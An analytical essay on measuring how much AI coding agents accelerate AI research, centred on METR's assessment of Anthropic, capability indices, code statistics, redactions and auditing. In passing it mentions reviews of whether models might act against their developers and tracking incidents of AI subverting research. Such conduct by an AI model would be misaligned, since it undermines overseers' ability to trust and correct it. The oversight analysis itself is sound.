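The limit of ten comes from computing power, and people disagree about how much it matters in practice. Anthropic argues in its system card that promising ideas need testing at scale, so progress doesn't rise in proportion to researchers' productivity. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed fourfold uplift, or about a 40-fold uplift. If progress grows as a constant power of uplift, the exponent would be about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would raise the pace by only 30%. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe. In Greenblatt's model, two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs,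 and an uplift of about 5.3 would double the pace. He understands that the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. By his formula, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast.

If Anthropic's estimate is right, faster coding can barely speed up research until companies have much more computing power. OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing power grew at the same time, so it's unclear whether faster coding contributed to the increase. But the drop in its researchers' requests for technical help suggests that they spend less time waiting for colleagues.

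There is little direct evidence of where researchers' time went once coding became quick. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings of developers in METR's 2025 trial. When they could use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up AI output (9% of their time) and waiting for the AI (4%), and they were idle somewhat more. Anthropic's staff now also spend time monitoring their agents. None of this shows whether researchers have more time to think about which experiments to run.

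### Time records and short experiments

An AI company could find out whether faster coding makes research faster by recording how its researchers spend their hours. The records should separate writing code by hand, directing agents, checking the agents' work, planning, analysing results, and waiting for computing power. For the years before agents, the company would have to reconstruct a rough baseline from calendars, editor logs, and commit times.

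For instance, researchers may once have spent 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code. If they now spend five hours directing agents and five checking their work, they have gained ten hours for planning and analysis. If directing and checking take ten hours each, the researchers have gained no time, and any increase in research must come from the additional code. These time totals would also narrow down the elasticity in Kwa's model, but they can't measure the value of the research.

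That requires an experiment in which some researchers work without AI. To reduce the selection problems of its second trial, METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. It also proposes offering people money to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which gives a rough idea of how much to offer. If that means 29% of the month's pay, a researcher who earns $40,000 a month would want about $5,800 to go without AI for two weeks.

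A company could ask 40 researchers to commit to a two-week experiment before they know whether they will be allowed to use AI. Managers would set each person's goals, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI. The company would then choose 20 people at random to work without AI, and senior researchers from other teams would rate the results without knowing who had used it.

The experiment could probably distinguish Greenblatt's figure from Kwa's even with three times as much noise as METR's first trial, because the gap between 1.55 and 2.5 is about six times that trial's standard error. Distinguishing 2 from 2.5 would take a much larger sample.

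The experiment could exaggerate the gain from AI, because people who haven't coded by hand for months will be slow at first and some internal tools may now be designed for agents. It could also understate the gain, because colleagues with AI could still fix bugs and build tools for the group without it. Because managers would set goals in advance, people couldn't choose the work that AI makes newly worthwhile, so a third group should use AI and choose its own goals. Two weeks is also too short for a large training run, and the people with AI may finish their code and then wait for the same chips as everyone else.

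## Whether growth in code matches growth in AI capability

Test scores can show whether a company's models are improving faster, even to someone who doesn't know how the company writes its code. If code counts track the pace of AI progress, the models' scores should have started to climb faster when the company's engineers began merging much more code, and the speedup should be about as large as the increase in code implies.

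Anthropic's scores have climbed faster since late 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated the new pace at about twice the old one, and the code figures imply a similar speedup. However, both estimates are so uncertain that their agreement is little evidence that the true speedups match.

### How an index merges many benchmarks

No benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend on its own. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses test scores to build a price index for AI services, notes that no benchmark in its data covers every model. People also stop using benchmarks once they saturate, meaning that the best models get almost everything right.

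Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this with item-response theory, a statistical method for comparing exam candidates who sat different papers. In the simplest version, which *Messier* (2026) applies to a large collection of agent test results, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)).

Suppose an old model solves 50% of an old benchmark and 12% of a new one. By the formula, the model's ability equals the old benchmark's difficulty, and the new benchmark is 2 units harder. A newer model has a score only on the new benchmark, where it solves 50%, so it is 2 units more able than the old model and would solve about 88% of the old benchmark. With hundreds of scores, a statistician finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all of them at once.

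These abilities have no natural unit. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it expresses ability as how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to anything outside them.

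Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third party's notes on the method. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks, whereas progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's index at the higher end.

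### Estimating a change of slope

To test for acceleration, Anthropic plots scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

score = c + s₁ × t + (s₂ − s₁) × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the break, s₁ the slope before it and s₂ the slope after it. The ratio s₂/s₁ measures the acceleration. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 29, the ratio is 1.9.

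The two lines have to meet, so a jump in scores can look like a change of slope. Suppose scores rise at a steady 15 points a year for two years, but one unusually large model adds a one-off 8 points halfway through the second year. If the break is placed at the start of the second year, the best fit has slopes of about 13.5 points a year before the break and 25.5 after it, which is an apparent 1.9-fold acceleration.

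The ratio also depends on the scale, which is a deeper problem. Nobody observes a task's difficulty directly, so the statistician has to assume how far apart tasks are. Suppose the best model's score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and from 145 to 174 in the next, which makes the second year's gain 1.9 times the first. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the statistician assumed, the newest models are closer together in capability too. Shrinking the gaps above 145 by a third leaves the ranking of models unchanged but reduces the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.3.

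For this reason, agreement between indices is only partly reassuring. *Messier* largely reproduces Epoch AI's ranking of models, but it compares ranks instead of absolute values. An estimate of acceleration is accurate only if the distances between models are also right.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

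In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

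Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Recent unreleased models make that harder to believe, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, which also fits quite well.

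| Analysis | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier Anthropic estimate, before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

METR offers two explanations for the value of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean the real acceleration is probably smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would distort the comparison. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

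The faster trend seems to have continued after the assessment. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic has since disclosed an internal model with a score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. That difference is about three months of progress at 29 points a year, the slope in dprkay's version of the chart.

### Computing power and other causes

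Training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so its growth is already reflected in the old slope. It could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing much faster. Suppose it used to grow fourfold a year and accounted for a third of the old 15 points. To reach 29 points with everything else unchanged, it would have to contribute 19 points instead of 5, which would require it to grow almost 200-fold a year. Even if training compute had accounted for all of the old progress, it would now have to grow about 15-fold a year.

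METR had Anthropic's internal data on training compute, so it could check for such a change. It is "confident that the acceleration was not due to an acceleration in the scaling" of that compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a later disclosure that is consistent with this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year, including some at the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. One unusually large model could still have caused a jump without any change in the long-run growth of compute.

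METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 on its own. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that AI now lets people test many more ideas, including experiments they used to skip because the coding would take a day or two. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. But steady growth in staff, like steady growth in training compute, is already part of the old slope, so it wouldn't explain the acceleration.

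In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. The industry's best score also began rising faster in 2024, the year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates that break to April 2024 and estimates a 90% acceleration. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this later break may come from the same change in training methods, which reached Anthropic a year or more after OpenAI.

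That is a serious alternative, and the public scores can't rule it out. It fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026, when METR thinks AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's reasons for the later judgement are redacted.

### What the code figures imply

Kwa's model converts the code output multiple into a researcher uplift. To get from there to a pace of progress, Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb:

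pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research pace of 2.83^0.55, or 1.8. This isn't directly comparable to METR's 1.9, though the two seem close, because AECI scores also rise with larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs. If they keep contributing at their old rate, the overall pace is 1/3 + 2/3 × the research pace, which is 1.5 for an uplift of 2.83. The table applies both calculations to all of Anthropic's recent code figures, assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

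| Period | Code output multiple | Researcher uplift | Pace of research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| First quarter 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter 2026, σ = 0.5 | 45 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter 2026, σ = 1 | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter 2026, σ = 2 | 45 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

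METR's 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025, so comparing it with any one quarter is misleading. With σ = 1 throughout, the overall pace averages 1.6 over the four quarters, close to the 1.7 that METR attributes to AI in its tentative split.

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Greenblatt's exponents and the share of time spent on coding are both judgements. The average also depends heavily on the third quarter, for which Anthropic may have counted more kinds of code, and falls to 1.4 without it. New research also takes time to reach a finished model. For improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, dprkay guesses that this takes three to six months. If the scores lag the code by one quarter, the code implies an average pace of only about 1.3.

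In this calculation, doubling the amount of code raises the estimated pace of research by only 21%, so very different amounts of code give similar estimates. If coding agents caused all of the acceleration, METR's confidence interval is compatible with anything from 8 to more than 100 times as much code, and the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with anything from less than 2 to more than 130 times as much. We therefore can't use METR's estimate to determine whether Anthropic's eightfold count is accurate, too high by a factor of two, or much too low.

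Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much more productive researchers have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and training compute is not growing any faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight in finding those improvements, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that labour may now be about 10 times as productive.

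In informal polls using emoji reactions on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treats the result as very loose evidence, and it supports Cotra's estimate only weakly because people tend to gain more speed than value. But in the simplest version of Kwa's model, an uplift of 10 would require 100 times as much code. If Cotra is right, AI must also be speeding up work other than coding, and researchers may have gained more than the code figures imply.

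METR's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate from the spring that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift. If that estimate is right, AI's part of the acceleration would take about an 18-fold uplift, which is more than even the staff in the Slack polls claim. Either computing power limits research less than Anthropic thought, or AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

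### Did the code improve the models, or the models the code?

Code counts may have risen because AI is accelerating research, even if they overstate the speedup. In that case, a company that merges far more code should then improve its models faster.

Both series may also have risen for the same reason, in which case neither would be much evidence about the other. A company that finds a better way to train models on programming tasks will get higher benchmark scores, and its staff will merge more code once they use those models, whether or not the extra code helps to build the next model. If Todd is right that the AECI gives heavy weight to agentic coding, it measures the same skill that raises code counts, which would strengthen the connection between the two series.

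Timing could help separate these explanations. If code drives progress, the slope of the index should have become steeper through 2026 as code output rose from 2.5 to more than 8 times the baseline. If the cause was a one-off change in training, the slope should have changed once and then stayed the same. METR's main fit uses a single line after October 2025. dprkay currently hypothesizes that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times, which would fit the code-driven explanation better. There are too few models to say which is right.

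In late 2025, engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as before, which implies an overall pace only 1.2 times as fast. If the slope really did almost double in October 2025, something other than the increase in code must have caused most of the change, as METR also believes.

OpenAI's code output may have accelerated without a matching acceleration in AI capability. Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) reads OpenAI's November data as a roughly eightfold rise in code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled out. Grendel1209 considers this evidence against METR's conclusions, because OpenAI's researchers have similar tools and should have sped up too. nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's scores as rising roughly in a straight line since the break in 2024, so there is no obvious second acceleration to match the extra code.

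Pretraining loss gives the opposite impression of OpenAI. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

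That doesn't mean OpenAI is making progress seven times as fast. Larger pretraining runs would also lower the loss, and a fall of 0.1 has no fixed equivalent in index points. Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in December, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Whether OpenAI has diverged from Anthropic's pattern therefore depends on which outcome one measures.

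### Doubts about the index

The AECI becomes less precise as models approach full marks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Under item-response theory, going from 97% to 99% correct requires as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 75%. A few questions that are badly written, or whose answers leaked into the training data, can then shift a model's score substantially. Companies respond by adding harder benchmarks, but they choose these with current models in mind. dprkay suspects that this tends to produce straight lines, whatever the real trend.

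*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such indices greatly overstate how well models do real work. Forecasters have used index scores to estimate METR time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks models complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The gap at OpenAI also grew between June and October. These figures compare tests on fixed tasks with work that staff chose to hand over, so the exact ratios mean little. A growing gap would still affect an estimate of acceleration, unlike a constant one, because scores would be rising faster than usefulness.

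METR reported in November that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Its new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

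Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. The index could therefore start rising twice as fast while models' ability to choose a good research question improves no faster than before. The code figures have the same weakness, since code is easier to check than a research plan. Both measures leave out abilities that are hard to check, so agreement between them is not evidence that those abilities have improved.

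### Telling the two explanations apart

Data from Anthropic over the next few quarters should provide some evidence. If its staff really do keep merging 45 times as much code as in 2024, the model with σ = 1 implies AECI scores will rise by about 34 points a year. If the jump to 45 came mostly from counting more kinds of code and the comparable figure is still near 8, the model implies a rise of about 23 points a year. A year of new AI models might be enough to distinguish between these two rates, provided that Anthropic doesn't change either measure and nothing else alters the pace.

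Data from one company can't show whether code and AI capability would still grow together under other conditions. That would take several quarters of data on both from several companies, all using the same definitions. Each company would also need to report its compute for training and for experiments, its number of researchers, and the date its staff first got each model. Without those figures, the effects of buying more chips or hiring faster would look like evidence for whichever explanation fit the company's code data.

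Adding companies won't be enough if each series is short. A company with eight times as much code should improve its models at 1.5 times the old pace, and one with twice as much code at 1.1 times. If each estimate were as uncertain as METR's, detecting the difference reliably would take about four such pairs, or eight companies, and there are fewer than eight at the frontier. Longer series would help more. If models keep arriving at a steady rate, doubling the period after the break cuts the error in the new slope by almost two thirds.

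A company whose code output and capability scores diverged would be the most informative. Suppose a company required people to review every change line by line, which kept its code output near twice the baseline while its competitors' output rose tenfold. If its models still improved as fast as its competitors' models for a year or more, with similar growth in computing power and staff, the competitors' extra code probably contributed little. If its models fell behind at about the rate the rule implies, code counts would be a more trustworthy sign of faster progress.

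## Who can check a company's figures

Comparing companies would help only if outsiders could trust their figures, but almost every figure on research automation comes from the company it describes. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after it filed to go public.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

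A high figure helps a company that sells coding agents, because it advertises that the company's own engineers use them. It may also attract investors, and engineers who want to work with the strongest tools. A low figure helps when the company's safety policy limits how fast AI may speed up its research, or when lawmakers are considering restrictions on self-improving AI. Rivals can also learn from a high figure that a particular approach is working.

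A company can satisfy both sets of incentives without making a false statement by giving different measures to different readers. Anthropic, for example, reported two figures that can both be accurate. In August 2026 it wrote in a safety report that AI had made its research less than twice as fast, and in its autumn filing for investors it reported that code per engineer had risen more than 45-fold.

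Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so a company also has a reason to disclose risks there. Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra notes. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters false numbers more than it deters vague definitions.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. In Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

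1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The updated definitions are more specific than the old ones, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but the company still has to choose the baseline. Suppose a capability index rose by 15 points a year on average before coding agents, and by 18 in the best year. If it now rises by 32 points a year, that rate is more than twice the average but less than twice the best year's.

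Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

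METR's point was reasonable. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, the true value has about a 44% chance of being above the threshold of 2. That chance is lower if the estimate was too high, as Anthropic believed, but readers of the public version couldn't tell that the estimate was close to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

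Anthropic's other public statements don't narrow the estimate much. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which came out about six weeks before METR's report. The phrases "at least 1.5", "not yet 2" and "may imminently meet" give quite different impressions, but all are compatible with a steady estimate just below 2.

Code statistics seem to have had little influence on the assessment. METR lists the internal data it received as training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speedup, forecasts and interviews. Anthropic wrote in the public report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That shows heavy use of AI, but neither condition of the threshold mentions code, so a company could report an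 AI code share of 99% without meeting the threshold, or meet it with a much lower share.

METR had been more critical of the corresponding section in February's Risk Report. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in that section, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, and asked for more leading indicators.

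### What METR could see and what it could publish

The terms on which METR worked with Anthropic varied considerably during 2026. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The November assessment of research acceleration was much more in-depth.

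| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September evaluation | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit |
| October review | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| November assessment | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

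Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, even though it had the most power over that review. It redacted most of the important evidence from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more information that Anthropic had reason to withhold. Deeper access can therefore improve an evaluator's judgement while making that judgement harder for the public to check.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes their access as equivalent to an employee's. METR's staff time on the acceleration assessment equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. Over eleven weeks, that comes to roughly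 half a year of one person's work.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Anthropic still gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them. Outsiders can test released models but not the internal "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

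Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

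METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's own findings depended on it. The redacted evidence includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

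Protecting a competitive advantage is a plausible reason to withhold some of this material. An account of which bottleneck Anthropic had removed, and how, could save a rival months. The reason is weaker for summary ratios, because a rival could learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from the figure of 1.97, which METR did publish. Anthropic could also release some of the evidence after a delay, once competitors had little to gain from it.

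METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Full publication would let other researchers argue for a different one, though it wouldn't settle everything. For now, most people learn only the headline finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. This summary omits the wide uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

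Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, requested METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, and Anthropic declined on grounds of commercial sensitivity. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), dated December 4, asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that reasons not to publish the report don't justify refusing to show it to a committee in private. Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

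### Ways to check the numbers

Publishing definitions would be the easiest improvement, and it would reveal no research secrets. If Anthropic stated which repositories, people and kinds of code it counts, outsiders would know whether the rise from 8 to 45 times the baseline reflects more code or a broader count. But outsiders still couldn't detect a false number unless it contradicted another one.

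Embedded evaluators such as METR can investigate things nobody thought to define in advance and ask staff what a number means. But the company chooses whom to admit, and a second team might weigh the same evidence differently. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

If companies reported confidentially to a government, they would not give information to rivals, and officials could compare companies that use the same definitions. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting research, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share, none of which is a count of code. Officials would need enough expertise to notice a misleading answer, and the public would have to trust the officials instead of the company.

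Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect the reports as industry-wide totals. Totals protect individual companies only if enough of them take part, because with two companies, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Totals can also hide whether one company is far ahead, which is what forecasters most want to know. If AI leads 20% of the research at three companies and 80% at a fourth of the same size, outsiders see only the average of 35%.

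An audit is narrower than METR's assessment. The auditor recalculates a specified figure from the original records using public rules, so another auditor should get the same answer.

### Auditing repository data

To check an AI code share or a code output multiple, an auditor would need:

- a complete list of the company's repositories, including archived and experimental ones
- the hosting service's log of merges, not only Git's history
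- the program that attributes lines to AI, its rules, and the agent logs it uses
- a staff list with roles, start dates and e-mail addresses
- a record of every change to these definitions since the baseline period.

The auditor should compare the repositories the company counted with the systems that build its products and start its training runs, since the company could otherwise leave out a repository in which people still write most of the code. The auditor should also sample merged code at random and ask the people responsible for it whether a person or an AI wrote it. Each line should have the same chance of being picked, because a few enormous changes may contain most of the code. If 20 out of 400 sampled lines credited to AI were written by people, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

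Git records are easy to fake. The author's name and date come from settings on the programmer's computer, and anyone can type a label naming Claude as co-author. A company that wanted to report a lower share of AI-written code could leave the labels out.

Changes to a repository's history are easier to detect. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so changing an old commit alters every later identifier. An auditor who saved the latest identifier each month could detect any later rewriting of that history, but not code that was already mislabelled.

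Agent logs would be a better check if someone outside the company held them. Most companies buy their coding agents, so an auditor could compare the logs with the supplier's bills, but Anthropic makes the agent, runs the model and stores the logs itself. Records of its computing use would offer a partial check. If Claude wrote ten million lines in a month at about ten tokens a line, it must have generated at least about 100 million tokens. Computing use far too low to produce that many would disprove the claim, but higher use would be only weak evidence for it, because agents generate a lot of text that never reaches a repository.

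Large-scale forgery would be risky, since many engineers would notice that the published figures didn't match their work. A company is more likely to choose a flattering definition or let agents merge code that nobody needs. Auditors could catch an undisclosed change of definition, but they would approve a total that included the useless code, because the count would be accurate.

### What the law requires

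California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It protects whistleblowers, who could reveal a manipulated figure. It also requires these developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries might cover automated research, but the law doesn't prescribe a way to measure it. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

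New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could examine research automation if a developer's framework includes a threshold like Anthropic's. But both laws mainly concern safety practices and incidents, and neither is known to require a standard measure of automation.

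Three federal proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing research automation. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the pace of progress, but not necessarily how much of the research AI does.

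OpenAI thinks tracking should be mandatory. Requiring it of every company would reduce the disadvantage to one that reports candidly while its rivals stay silent. But a tracking requirement would not by itself make companies publish their figures or admit an auditor. A law would also have to define the measures, or one company could report the share of merged lines written by AI while another counted accepted autocomplete suggestions.
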